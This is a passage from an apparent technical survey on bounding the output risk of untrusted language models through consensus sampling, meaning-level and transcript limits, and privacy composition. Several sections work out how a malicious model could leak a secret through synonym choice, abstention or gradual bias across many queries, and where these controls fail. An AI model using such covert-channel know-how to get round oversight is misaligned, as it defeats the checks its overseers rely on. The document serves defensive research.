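Emde and colleagues also point out that if the system rejects "The cow drinks milk" as a reply to "What does a cow drink?", it will still reject it when the user tells the model to repeat that sentence, because the instruction makes the sentence even more likely under L. The attacker has to find a prompt that makes the reply less likely, which is hard for someone who needs one exact sentence. Someone who needs only the content could ask for randomly varied wording, and each extra bit of random choice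 per token lowers the left side of the test by one bit per token.

The meaning of an answer can also depend on the question, which the guide model doesn't receive. "Once a year" is a good answer when the question is how often to file a tax return, but a bad one when it is how often to shower.

### Grouping texts by meaning

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, define a semantic equivalence class as a set of texts that share a meaning. A model's probability for the class is the sum of its probabilities for the texts in it. With m for such a class, p(m) = Σ p(y) over all y in m, and a meaning-level ratio limit requires

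q(m) ≤ R · p(m), for every meaning m.

The whole-output ratio limit implies this one, because summing q(y) ≤ R · p(y) over all the texts y in m gives q(m) ≤ R · p(m). This is the event bound with m as the set.

The reverse is false, so the meaning-level limit is logically weaker than the whole-output limit. Suppose the benign model always answers "Take two tablets" and the deployed system always answers "Take 2 tablets". Both give the same meaning a probability of 1, so the meaning-level limit holds with R = 1. But the deployed system's text has probability zero under the benign model, so no value of R satisfies the whole-output limit.

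A bound on meanings still gives an event bound for any unsafe set of complete meanings. If every wording of some harmful advice belongs to one class, the bound covers all 10¹¹ wordings together. If an unsafe set contains only some wordings of a meaning, the bound is R times the benign probability of the entire meaning, which may be close to 1.

In return, the models overlap more. The meaning overlap of two models is the sum, over all meanings, of the smaller of their two probabilities. Grouping wordings by meaning can never reduce overlap, because the smaller of two totals is at least the sum of the smaller terms in each pair. In the tablet example, the overlap rises from 0 to 1. For the two models that differed only in their use of commas and dashes, the overlap is also 1 at any length, if punctuation doesn't count as part of the meaning.

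Consensus sampling on meanings would need each model's probability for a meaning, and that is a sum over more wordings than any computer could list. Kalai and colleagues introduce their algorithm with a simpler idea that avoids probabilities. Draw one output from each of two models, and if the outputs are identical (a "jinx"), return that output. Even if one model is malicious, the other wrote the same thing independently. With long texts this almost never happens, but two drafts can easily have the same meaning. The chance that both have meaning m is p₁(m) · p₂(m), which is at most the smaller of the two. With up to R attempts,

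q(m) ≤ R · min{p₁(m), p₂(m)}.

This is the same kind of guarantee that consensus sampling gives for two models, and it does not rely on either model to report truthful probabilities. However, it leads to more abstention on open questions. McCabe and colleagues' test set includes questions with up to 722 correct answers that differ in meaning. Two honest models that choose evenly among 722 answers have an overlap of 1, but their drafts agree on average only once in 722 attempts.

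Models agree much more often on questions with one correct answer. In *Anchor and Check*, Chejarla (2026) compared eight models on six question-answering tasks. When a model's answer was right, a model from a different family agreed 67% to 97% of the time, depending on the task. When the answer was wrong, the second model gave the same wrong answer 19% to 44% of the time, and a second sample from the original model did so more often, 41% to 77% of the time.

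A stricter version acted on an answer only if it matched both the other family's answer and the first model's answer to an alternative prompt. It acted on 70% of the questions, with an error rate of 5.4%, compared with 23.6% across all questions. The figures show that different model families share many errors, which matters because no agreement rule can remove a harmful answer that the safe models also give. The errors weren't deliberate, so the figures don't measure how well the method would work against an attack.

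### What free choice of words can carry

A text with 67 places where either of two synonyms fits can carry a 67-bit number without any change in meaning. The meaning-level limit would allow a malicious model to send such a number every time, even with R = 1. The whole-output limit makes this practically impossible.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a more general limit for exact texts. On average, one answer from consensus sampling can reveal at most log₂(R + 1) bits about a random secret beyond what the safe models would reveal. For R = 4, that is 2.3 bits. If the limit applies only to meanings, each free choice between two synonyms can add another bit.

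One way to prevent this is to take the wording away from the untrusted models. Let a trusted program w write the final text from the meaning alone. Then

q(y) = q(m) · w(y | m) ≤ R · p(m) · w(y | m).

The right side is R times the probability of getting y if the benign model chose the meaning and the same program wrote the text. The whole-output limit therefore holds if we treat that combination as the benign model. But the program must not use the untrusted model's text, because a paraphrase may preserve a hidden message. Kalai and colleagues note that paraphrasing can often destroy such messages, but more advanced schemes for hiding them survive it.

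Planted security holes cause a more basic problem, because a login page with a concealed flaw appears to do the same job as a sound one. Whoever groups the programs may well put the two together, and the deployed system could then return the flawed page every time. The event bound on exact texts covered even flaws that nobody could recognise, but the bound on meanings covers only harms that the grouping separates from harmless text.

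### Distances between texts

Vyas and colleagues suggest replacing the comparison of exact texts with one that accounts for how similar texts are. Their main candidate is the earthmover distance between the deployed system's distribution and the benign model's. It is the smallest total movement needed to turn the first distribution into the second by shifting probability from one text to another, where each shift counts as the probability moved times the distance between the texts. The distance between two texts could be the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, or a measure of how much their meanings differ.

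A limit D on this cost gives only a weak event bound. The cheapest plan pairs each output of the deployed system with an output of the benign model. If the deployed output is harmful, then either its partner lies within some distance δ of it, or the two are further apart than δ, which happens with probability at most D/δ. So

q(U) ≤ p(U_δ) + D/δ,

where U_δ contains every text within distance δ of a harmful one. With D = 0.01 and δ = 1, up to 1% of outputs could be harmful however safe the benign model is.

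Edit distance is a particularly poor measure here. "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg" differ by one character, so if the second is a dangerous overdose, U_δ also contains the correct advice. The benign model often gives that advice, so the bound is useless.

Vyas and colleagues also propose moving the deployed system's distribution by at most an earthmover distance D, then applying the ratio limit to the result. The meaning-level ratio limit is the special case of this combination in which texts with the same meaning are at distance zero and all others are infinitely far apart. No finite D then allows probability to move between meanings, and the extra term D/δ disappears.

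For very long outputs, they consider comparing passages. Ten generated pages might acceptably contain 100 words from a protected work if those words are scattered, but not if they all fall within a 200-word stretch. This rule makes sense for copyright, where scattered borrowing matters less. It would be a bad rule for dangerous instructions, which someone can follow even if they are spread over ten pages of ordinary text.

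### Ways to raise the overlap

Developers could make honest models agree more often on exact texts instead of relaxing the limit. This is easiest for short answers. On a yes-or-no question, two models that agree on the answer also agree on the text, and Kalai and colleagues expect considerable overlap for answers such as chemical formulas and factual identifications.

For longer outputs, they suggest using a small model that is unlikely to hide anything in its text. In one version, the large models write only short hints and the small model writes the answer. If consensus sampling selects the hint, the earlier derivation for a trusted program applies with hints in place of meanings. The large models then need to overlap only on the hint. In the example of commas and dashes, a hint with two such choices has an overlap of 89%. The small model must still be capable of turning a hint into a useful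 answer, and safe enough that it doesn't produce a harmful answer from an innocent hint.

In another version, the small model writes complete answers and the large models accept or reject them. As with a quantilizer, if they accept a fraction v of the drafts, no text can become more than 1/v times as probable as under the small model, even if a large model is malicious. If the task is to prove a theorem and one in a million drafts is a valid proof, the factor is a million, which would still keep the chance of sending a particular 67-bit number below 10⁻¹⁴. The problem is that the small model would have to write about a million drafts to produce one valid proof.

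Developers could lessen that drawback by training large models to stay close to the small one while producing valid answers. Kalai and colleagues propose all of these as research directions and report no experiments on them.

### How well software recognises the same meaning

Most methods for grouping texts by meaning come from research on answers that language models make up. To detect these, researchers sample several answers to the same question from a model, group them by meaning, and treat a wide spread of meanings as a sign that the model is guessing. Two texts usually count as having the same meaning if a model trained to recognise entailment judges that each entails the other.

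If the software splits one meaning into two groups, the limit becomes stricter than necessary and the system abstains more. Merging a harmful meaning with a harmless one makes the bound less safe, because the limit then applies to their combined probability. Suppose the benign model gives harmful advice with probability 10⁻⁹ and harmless advice with probability 0.5. If the software groups them together, a limit of R = 2 allows the system to give the harmful advice every time.

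Both kinds of error occur. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that an entailment model grouped short answers with 94% accuracy, and that most of its errors were unnecessary splits, such as separating two long-winded ways of saying "I don't know". Chejarla checked 200 pairs of short factual answers that a smaller entailment model had merged, and found that about 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. That model's groupings were also slightly worse than simple word matching for detecting a language model's mistakes. These error rates come from ordinary answers, whereas an attacker would look for cases where these models fail.

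People don't always agree on the right grouping either. For *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), two annotators rated how well software had grouped factual claims, and their ratings correlated at only 0.44. *Calibrated?* (2026), which groups medical answers by their core clinical idea, calls the task "inherently underdetermined" because several groupings can be valid at different levels of abstraction. It argues that a measure of uncertainty needs only a reasonable grouping. A safety bound needs more than that, because the study tells the model to group answers even if they differ in level of detail, which could put a correct dose and a tenfold overdose in the same group.

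The definition of a meaning-level limit also assumes that if A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. Practical tests of sameness can violate this assumption. In Chejarla's system, the date "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which don't match each other. A text's group can then depend on the order in which the software processes the texts.

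*What and Whose Knowledge?* adds a claim to a group if it matches any one member. A chain of small differences could therefore link two very different claims, although a later step breaks up large groups. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) avoids such chains by comparing each new answer only with the most probable member of each group. It asks several versions of a model whether the two answers are the same, and merges them only if every version gives a probability of at least 50% that they are. A similar rule could help when some of the models comparing the answers may be malicious, since one honest model could prevent a wrong merge.

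Small samples also miss rare meanings. McCabe and colleagues calculate that, under a simple model of how common different meanings are, ten samples should miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four. So an operator can't use a handful of samples to show that a harmful meaning is rare under the benign model. The agreement test on pairs of drafts doesn't require showing this, because a draft with the harmful meaning can't have a match if the safe model never writes one.

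### Harm that no program can recognise

A general objection to rules about meaning is that perhaps no program can tell which texts are harmful. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) base one version of this objection on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property. A filter therefore can't correctly sort all possible programs into harmful and harmless ones. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

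Their second argument also covers texts of limited length. Suppose a user can tell the model to encode its answer with any reversible code, and the filter doesn't know the code. Any innocent text could then be the encoded form of a harmful one. A filter that must reject harmful texts however they are encoded would have to reject all texts or none. The argument assumes that the model can apply any such code without mistakes.

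Neither argument undermines the event bound for exact texts, because it holds for every unsafe set, including sets that no program can recognise. An encoded text has a probability under the benign model like any other text, so if the benign model would hardly ever write it in response to the same prompt, the deployed system can't write it often. But the bound gives little protection if the benign model also readily encodes harmful answers, because the benign risk is then high, whether or not anyone can read the code.

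A meaning-level limit is more open to error because someone has to decide which texts mean the same thing. For programs, this question is undecidable in general by Rice's theorem. But the software can be restricted to merging programs it can prove equivalent, such as those that differ only in layout and variable names. If it finds no proof, it keeps the programs separate, which reduces overlap but not safety.

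*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using cryptography. The paper assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a long computation. It then proves that for every language model M, there is another model M′ whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the outputs of M, even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

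They concede that models built for such proofs can be contrived, but they note that weaknesses which first looked artificial have led to real attacks, including the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016.

The theorem concerns filters that read the prompt and the answer. A likelihood bound also uses the probabilities that the models give to the answer. Suppose the benign model M seldom produces outputs that are harmful by the standard in question. If M′ gives each whole output at most R times the probability that M does, then M′ produces harmful outputs at most R times as often as M. This bound requires a benign model for comparison and the true probabilities from both models, and the theorem provides neither.

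Grouping by meaning loses this advantage. Any grouping that a program can compute efficiently could also serve as a filter. If some group were noticeably more common under M′ than under M, checking for that group would help distinguish the two models, which the theorem rules out. So every group that occurs at all often must have nearly the same probability under both models, and a limit on meanings would let M′ answer almost freely. A trusted program that wrote the final text would prevent this harm, because M′ could then influence only the choice of group, and it chooses groups almost exactly as M does.

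### Harms that belong to no single output

The event bound also assumes that harm is a property of individual outputs. Kalai and colleagues note that their results extend to graded harm, where each output has a score between zero and some maximum. The deployed system's expected harm is then at most R times that of the safe models.

Unfair treatment is harder to capture because it can consist entirely of individually acceptable outputs. Suppose a system writes decisions on loan applications, and the benign model rejects 20% of applicants from each of two towns. With R = 2, the deployed system could reject 40% of applicants from one town and none from the other. With R = 1.05, a system that always answers would have to keep both rates between 16% and 21%. A likelihood bound can limit unequal treatment only if R is very close to 1. Consensus sampling can run at R = 1, but it may then abstain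 more often for one town than for the other, which could itself be unfair.

Other harms have little to do with what the system writes. Kalai and colleagues mention that making capable systems safer may lead to wider use and so to more job losses, which no limit on output probabilities would prevent. A user can also assemble something harmful from several answers that may each be harmless, so a set of unsafe single outputs need not contain any of them.

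## Harm spread over several queries

The event bound limits the risk of one answer to one prompt. But a popular system answers billions of prompts a day, and one user can ask many questions and combine the answers. The protection left after n queries depends on where the harm lies and on what the benign model would have done with the same prompts.

| Where the harm lies | What the benign model does | Limit on the risk after n queries |
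|---|---|---|
| In a single output, which the user has n chances to get | Gives it with probability at most ε per query | n · R · ε |
| In the series as a whole | Gives the whole series with small probability P | Rⁿ · P |
| In the series as a whole | Usually gives the whole series | None |

### Repeated chances at one harmful output

If the benign model's risk is at most ε for each of n prompts, each answer from the deployed system is harmful with probability at most Rε. The probability that at least one answer is harmful is at most the sum of these bounds, nRε. With ε = 10⁻⁹ and R = 4, someone who tries a thousand times succeeds with probability at most 4 in a million. An operator who serves a billion such prompts a day may still see an average of up to four harmful outputs daily.

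The total rises because the benign model would also have had n chances to fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the probability of at least one harmful output in n independent queries as

1 − (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the risk on query i. Multiplying every pᵢ by R multiplies this probability by at most R. So if both systems answered the same n prompts, the deployed system would still be at most R times as likely as the benign model to produce something harmful along the way.

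Small risks add up at the scale of real use. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five safety-trained open models. With greedy decoding, the models gave harmful answers to between 0.3% and 16.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, between 17.9% and 99.5% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74%. These figures depend heavily on the automated judge that scored the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would put the share at 63% even if every answer were harmless.

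The same pattern appears on a smaller scale with fewer attempts. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether assistants with a long-term memory bring up stored facts where they don't belong. Between one attempt and three, the failure rate rose from 1.5% to 4.0% for GPT-5.2, from 7.5% to 17.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 32% to 59% for Llama 4 Maverick. These increases are all less than threefold and smaller than the formula would give if every prompt were equally risky, which suggests that some prompts are much more likely to fail than others. In the attack on image generators discussed earlier, repeated requests raised the rate of infringing pictures from 0.40% to 13.64% with captions from the training data, and from 8.52% to 77.36% with specially written prompts, according to Cohen's paper on copyright.

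The limit nRε holds only if ε covers the riskiest prompt in the series. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no intent to attack the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues found that the few worst prompts often account for much of the total risk, but that their risk grows predictably with the number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

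Operators can also measure the risk of a single prompt with fewer samples than they would need from the model itself. Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful text more often. They weight each harmful output by its likelihood ratio, the original model's probability divided by the unsafe version's, and average the results. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate a risk of about one in 10,000. Checking a benign model for a risk of one in four million would be harder, because the 10,000 direct samples they used for comparison are too few to confirm an estimate that low.

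### Harm that exists only in the transcript

A user can also learn something harmful from a series of outputs even if none is harmful alone. The unsafe set must then contain transcripts, each recording all the prompts and outputs in order.

Let t be a transcript with prompts x₁ to xₙ and outputs y₁ to yₙ, and let hᵢ stand for everything that came before prompt i. The user sends xᵢ next with probability u(xᵢ | hᵢ). With the deployed system, the transcript has probability

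Q(t) = u(x₁ | h₁) · q(y₁ | x₁, h₁) · … · u(xₙ | hₙ) · q(yₙ | xₙ, hₙ).

The probability P(t) that the same user would have had this conversation with the benign model is the same product with p in place of q. A user may choose each prompt in response to earlier answers, but after the same history they choose with the same probabilities, whichever system wrote the answers. The user's factors therefore appear in both products and cancel:

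Q(t) / P(t) = [q(y₁ | x₁, h₁) / p(y₁ | x₁, h₁)] · … · [q(yₙ | xₙ, hₙ) / p(yₙ | xₙ, hₙ)] ≤ Rⁿ.

Summing over a set H of harmful transcripts gives Q(H) ≤ Rⁿ · P(H).

This holds no matter how the user chooses the prompts. But if an AI agent writes its own next prompt, that prompt is one of the system's outputs and needs a ratio limit too.

The limit applies afresh to each query, so the factor multiplies with every query, just as it did with every token under a per-token limit. With R = 4, it exceeds one million after ten queries and one trillion after twenty. The limit would therefore allow a ten-query series that the benign model produces once in a million conversations to occur with certainty. By contrast, ten chances at a single harmful output raise the limit on the risk only tenfold.

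### A secret sent in pieces

We can work through this growth using numbers from an experiment by Kalai and colleagues on 64-bit strings. They combined three sources by consensus sampling with s = 2. Of the two honest sources, one flipped a fair coin for every bit and the other produced a one 52% of the time. The unsafe source also flipped fair coins, except at m secret positions, where it always wrote an m-bit message. They counted an output as unsafe if it had the message in those positions, whichever source produced it.

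The researchers tried messages of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits and values of R from 1 to 5, with 20,000 trials per setting. As the theory predicts, consensus sampling suppressed long messages more strongly than short ones, and it abstained less often as R increased.

The fair source produces a given 16-bit message by chance with probability 1/65,536. The biased source does so about as often, depending on the message. The event bound for a message sent in one output is therefore about R/65,536. A one-bit message appears in half of all honest outputs, so its bound is R/2, which rules nothing out when R is 2 or more.

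The table shows what happens at R = 4 if a sender spreads one 16-bit message over several outputs. The last column applies the algorithm's formula to the three sources and averages over all possible messages.

| Number of outputs | Bits in each | Limit on receiving the whole message | Calculated chance with consensus sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.006% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.02% | 0.006% |
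| 4 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 8 | 2 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1 | None | 0.3% |

The experiment tested only single outputs, so the figures for several outputs are calculations. Even for a single 16-bit output, 20,000 trials are too few to measure the rate, because the expected number of successes is below one.

A system could do everything the limit allows by always returning the correct bit. It would be only twice as likely as a fair coin to return that bit, so it would satisfy R = 2 on every output and still deliver all 16 bits with certainty.

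Consensus sampling does much better than this because it still accepts many honest drafts with the wrong bit. When it returns an answer, a one-bit message is correct about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. All 16 bits get through on the first attempt only about 0.3% of the time, but that is some 90 times as often as when the sender puts the whole message in one output. Repetition removes most of the remaining protection. With about 1,000 answers in total, a majority vote on each bit would recover the whole message with 99% probability.

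### How much each answer can leak

Kalai and colleagues' limit of log₂(R + 1) bits per answer uses R + 1 instead of R because abstaining can also carry information. Suppose R = 1, so the system never returns any text more often than an honest model would. It could still return an honest draft whenever a secret bit is 1 and abstain whenever it is 0. The user would learn one bit, the most the formula allows (log₂(1 + 1) = 1), without seeing any suspicious text.

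To include abstention in the proof, Kalai and colleagues compare the system with a benign model that also abstains with probability 1/(R + 1) and otherwise writes as before. The deployed system is at most R + 1 times as likely as this model to return any text. It is also at most R + 1 times as likely to abstain, because no probability exceeds 1. The R + 1 bound therefore holds for every outcome the user can observe.

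If the prompt is related to the secret, even an honest answer may reveal something about the secret. For this case, Kalai and colleagues use maximal leakage, which measures how much an answer improves the best possible guess at it. They prove that the same limit holds for this measure.

Over n queries, the factor becomes (R + 1)ⁿ. Suppose the secret is a random 67-bit number and the benign model contains no information about it. A user who has seen n answers can then guess it with probability at most (R + 1)ⁿ · 2⁻⁶⁷. At R = 4, each answer can carry up to 2.3 bits. After 28 queries, the chance of a correct guess is at most about 25%, but after 29 the limit exceeds 1 and no longer rules out the user knowing the whole number.

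In practice, leaking 67 bits may take many more than 29 queries. In the bit-string example, an answer that is right 70% of the time carries about 0.11 bits, a twentieth of what the limit allows. At that rate, 67 bits would take around 600 answers even with perfectly efficient coding. A better-designed unsafe model might leak faster, and no published proof rules this out. Kalai and colleagues list the build-up of leakage over repeated sampling as a limitation of their method and leave extending it to repeated interactions for future work.

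### Rebuilding a dataset from biased coin flips

Cohen proves that no limit above zero on each query is tight enough to solve the problem in general. For any dataset and any k > 0, there is a model that stays within k bits of pure coin flips on every query, yet a user can recover the entire dataset from it with a probability above 99%. Coin flips are an ideal benign model for copyright because they are generated without access to anyone's work.

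For k below 1, the proof has these steps:

1. Write the dataset as a string of L bits. A prompt names a position in the string, and each answer is a single bit.
2. The benign model ignores the prompt and flips a fair coin.
3. Set β = 2ᵏ − 1. The trained model returns the true bit at the named position with probability (1 + β)/2, and otherwise returns the wrong bit.
4. The true bit is then 1 + β = 2ᵏ times as probable as under a fair coin, and the wrong bit is less probable than under a fair coin. The max divergence is therefore exactly k bits for every such prompt.
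5. The user asks about each position many times and keeps the majority answer. With enough repetitions, each bit is wrong with probability below 1/(100L), so the chance of any mistake in the L bits is below 1%.

If k is 1 or more, the user doesn't need to vote. The model can return k bits of the dataset (rounded down to a whole number) in each answer, because fair coin flips would produce those bits with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ.

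For k = 0.1, the model returns the true bit 53.6% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote over about 4,500 queries per bit is enough to recover a dataset of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters of text), or 4.5 million queries in all. Tightening the limit slows recovery but never stops it. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to 1/k², so at k = 0.01 the user needs about 480,000 per bit.

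Vyas et al. argued that a few leaked bits are unlikely to infringe copyright, because the law doesn't protect single words and short phrases. This is a good argument about one output, but the leaked bits can add up over many outputs. Vyas et al. also noted that a model could store its entire training set and still meet their criterion, as long as its outputs stayed close to those of the safe model. Cohen's model does this, and releases the stored data a fraction of a bit at a time.

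The construction is artificial, since nobody wants a model that answers with single biased bits, and the user has to know how to read them. Cohen remarks that the proof also works with more realistic benign models, if the dataset determines the bias of a hash (a short code computed from the text) of each answer. Each answer could then read like ordinary prose. He also accepts that the criterion may give useful protection in many natural settings. The theorem therefore shows what the definition permits, but is little evidence about models trained in the usual way. This limitation is less reassuring for AI safety than for copyright, because consensus sampling is meant to handle models designed to do harm.

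Some signals can convey a bit in far fewer answers than a biased coin would need flips. As Vyas and colleagues explain, their criterion limits only how much more probable an output can become, whereas differential privacy also limits how much less probable it can become. With R = 1.01, a system may completely avoid a phrase that the benign model uses in 0.99% of its answers. The benign model has a 99% chance of using the phrase at least once in 500 answers, so the user can learn one bit from the phrase's absence in the system's answers. A coin whose bias obeys the same limit would need about 54,000 flips to convey a bit with the same reliability.

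### Noise that averages out

Database researchers met this problem two decades earlier. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) modelled a database as a string of bits and a query as a request for the sum of some of them. They showed how to reconstruct the data from noisy answers. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* describes how this discovery led directly to differential privacy. It also quotes a textbook in which Dwork and Roth warn against "overly accurate answers to too many questions", a principle they call the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery.

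*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) finds the same averaging effect in language model agents that add random noise to private numbers before disclosing them. If the agent draws new noise each time, an attacker who asks q extra questions gets q + 1 independent readings of the same number. The error in the attacker's estimate then shrinks in proportion to 1/√(q + 1), so 16 readings reduce it to a quarter.

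*Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) studies leakage in the other direction, from users' prompts. It gave 60 test firms 16 questions each, all containing the price and cost of the same product in disguised form. When each question used a new random disguise, the attacker recovered the true figures more often as the number of linked questions grew. When a firm reused one disguise throughout, the success rate stayed close to the rate for a single question. The intervals around these results are wide, about ten percentage points either way.

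Leakage in ordinary use can be far below these limits and follow a different pattern. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed systems of several AI agents for up to 20 scripted turns and counted first-time disclosures of protected values. Of 339 such disclosures, 62% came in the second and third turns, and the study found no evidence of sustained accumulation. New disclosures did continue, however, with another 109 values first appearing between turns 4 and 20, at a fairly steady rate of about six per turn. These agents disclosed values openly when the conversation led to them, and nobody had designed them to leak a secret gradually. The study therefore suggests what typical behaviour looks like, but it can't show how close a malicious model could come to the limit.

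### When the benign model would give every piece

In the examples with secret messages, the benign model would almost never have produced the harmful series, and the protection disappeared only because the factor Rⁿ grew so large. In other cases, the benign model would readily have given the user everything.

Suppose a company's assistant answers questions about average pay. In May, the ten members of a team earn 50,000 on average. By June, one has left, and the other nine, whose pay hasn't changed, earn 48,000 on average. Each answer is a routine statistic, but anyone with both can work out what the person who left earned. The ten salaries add up to 500,000 and the nine to 432,000, so that person earned 68,000.

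An honest model that answers questions about averages would give both figures with probability close to 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1 for each answer and for the whole transcript. The bound Q(H) ≤ Rⁿ · P(H) still holds, but it rules nothing out because P(H) is already close to 1.

As with the phishing email, neither a smaller R nor consensus sampling would help, because honest models also assign these answers high probability. The leakage limit excludes this case by definition, because it counts only information beyond what the safe models would reveal.

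The same problem arises when a user assembles dangerous knowledge from answers that the benign model would also give. A ratio limit could prevent this only if the benign model became less likely to supply the next piece as the earlier ones accumulated. In the pay example, it would have to take the May answer into account in June and withhold the new average. A benign model that receives each prompt on its own can't do this, because it gives the June figure the same high probability whatever the user has already learned.

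## Guarantees that cover a whole series of queries

There are four main ways to extend protection from one answer to a whole series, and they limit quite different things.

| Approach | What it limits | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript budget | How much more probable a series of answers can be than under the benign model | The benign model rarely gives the harmful series | Service stops or gets worse when the budget runs out |
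| Private training | The influence of any one training item on everything the model writes | The harmful content comes from one item | A weaker model and expensive data cleaning |
| Inference limit | What a user can learn about a forbidden answer from all replies together | The operator knows the forbidden questions and what users already believe | Most replies are empty |
| Cumulative monitor | Nothing for certain, but it may catch a harmful series in time | The operator can tell which requests belong together | False alarms and surveillance |

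### A budget for the whole transcript

A limit of R on each answer becomes Rⁿ over n answers. A transcript budget sets one limit for the whole series instead. After each answer, the software adds the logarithm of the answer's likelihood ratio to a running total, and it restricts the next answer so that the total can't exceed K bits. Every transcript t then satisfies Q(t) ≤ 2^K · P(t). Summing over a set H of harmful transcripts gives

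Q(H) ≤ 2^K · P(H),

whether the user asks ten questions or ten million. With K = 20, a harmful series that the benign model would produce once in a billion conversations has a probability of at most about one in a thousand.

How long the budget lasts depends on how much the software deducts for each answer. If it always deducts the maximum, which is 2 bits at R = 4, a 20-bit budget covers ten answers. Deducting the actual log-likelihood ratio uses less of the budget, because an answer that is equally likely under both models uses none of it, and an answer that is less likely under the deployed system than under the benign model adds bits back. The bound still holds because it applies to the total. Large additions are rare, since the chance that a user's total deduction ever falls ten bits below zero is at most one in 1,024.

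With consensus sampling, the operator doesn't know which models are benign and so can't calculate the actual ratio. But a formula that Kalai and colleagues derive suggests a suitable charge. For a given prompt, the algorithm returns every text with the same multiple of its average probability under the s models that like it least. That multiple is

(1 − (1 − Z)^R) / Z,

where Z is again the chance that a single attempt returns something. No group of s models can have a lower average, so charging the logarithm of this multiple is enough whichever s models are benign. At R = 4 and Z = 0.9, an answer costs 0.15 bits, and 20 bits last for about 130 answers. At Z = 0.1, it costs 1.8 bits, and the budget lasts for 11.

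The operator would have to estimate Z for each prompt by making extra attempts, and a malicious model could use up the budget by lowering Z. Abstentions must also count against the budget, because users can see them. If the benign model in the comparison also abstains 1% of the time, each answer uses another 0.0145 bits of the budget and each abstention uses at most 6.6 bits.

When the budget runs out, the operator can refuse further requests or hand the user over to the benign model. The budget runs out quickly if the deployed system is much more capable than the benign one. At the rate measured for anchored decoding on ordinary prompts, 20 bits would cover about 16 tokens of imitating the stronger model across all answers combined. Picking the best of 64 drafts uses up to 6 bits each time, so the same budget would cover three answers. If the operator refills the budget every month, a patient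 user gets 240 bits in a year.

The budget also does not prevent a series of answers that the benign model would readily produce, such as the two in the pay example, which use almost none of it.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* extends consensus sampling with a version that doesn't abstain, called Reliable Consensus Sampling, and adds a feedback step that uses past results. If someone later judges an answer to be unsafe, the software identifies the model that gave that answer the highest probability and excludes it from similar tasks in future. In simulations, this step identified unsafe models with about 90% accuracy.

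The paper's risk bound, however, covers a single response, so risk still accumulates over many responses. The feedback step also requires someone to recognise the harm, which the original bound did not. If one exclusion in ten removes a safe model, these mistakes can leave safe models in the minority. For example, when three of five models are safe, two such mistakes leave one safe model and two unsafe ones.

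### Limits in one direction and in both

Differential privacy has a well-developed theory, called composition, of how such totals grow. The privacy limit, ε, is a log-likelihood ratio in nats. It applies in both directions, so no result may become more than e^ε times or less than e^−ε times as probable. By simple addition, 100 steps at ε = 0.1 total 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000.

The advanced composition theorem gives a lower total. For n steps it is

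ε · √(2n · ln(1/δ)) + n · ε · (e^ε − 1),

where δ is a small probability that the bound has to add on top. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the two terms are 5.26 and 1.05, so the total is about 6.3 and the factor about 550. A harmful transcript then has a probability of at most 550 times its benign probability, plus one in a million.

The total is lower because probabilities sum to 1, so if some answers become more probable, others become less so. When both changes are small, they nearly cancel. At ε = 0.1, the average log ratio is at most about 0.01 per answer, which gives the second term. The first term allows for the chance that a run of answers consists mostly of those that became more probable. A privacy filter uses the same reasoning to decide when to stop. It tracks the limits used so far and stops before the total exceeds a preset value, even if each step's limit depends on earlier results.

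None of this works if the limit applies in only one direction. Suppose the deployed system copies the benign model except that it never gives a certain kind of answer, which the benign model gives 9.5% of the time. All other answers then become 1/0.905, or e^0.1, times as probable. Each answer the user sees adds exactly 0.1 to the log of the probability ratio, and no answer reduces it, because the answers that lost probability never appear. After 100 answers the total is exactly 10. The benign model would avoid that kind of answer 100 times in a row in about one in 22,000 conversations, while the deployed system does so every time. Allowing an extra one-in-a-million probability makes practically no difference.

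The whole-output ratio limit, near access-freeness and consensus sampling all limit how far the system's probabilities can rise above the benign model's, but not how far they can fall below. Chen and colleagues note that this gives designers some flexibility, which is important for safety because a limit in both directions would stop the system from being much safer than the benign model. At ε = 0.1, the system would have to keep at least 90% of the benign model's probability for every output, including the harmful ones. Consensus sampling breaks such a limit whenever it rejects a text that one benign model is likely to write and another never writes.

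Even with limits in both directions, advanced composition helps only when the limits are tight. For R = 4, ε is about 1.39, and the formula gives a larger total than simple addition for any number of queries. A transcript budget that counts actual ratios doesn't need the theorem, because its running total stays low if increases and decreases cancel and rises otherwise.

### Training that limits the influence of one item

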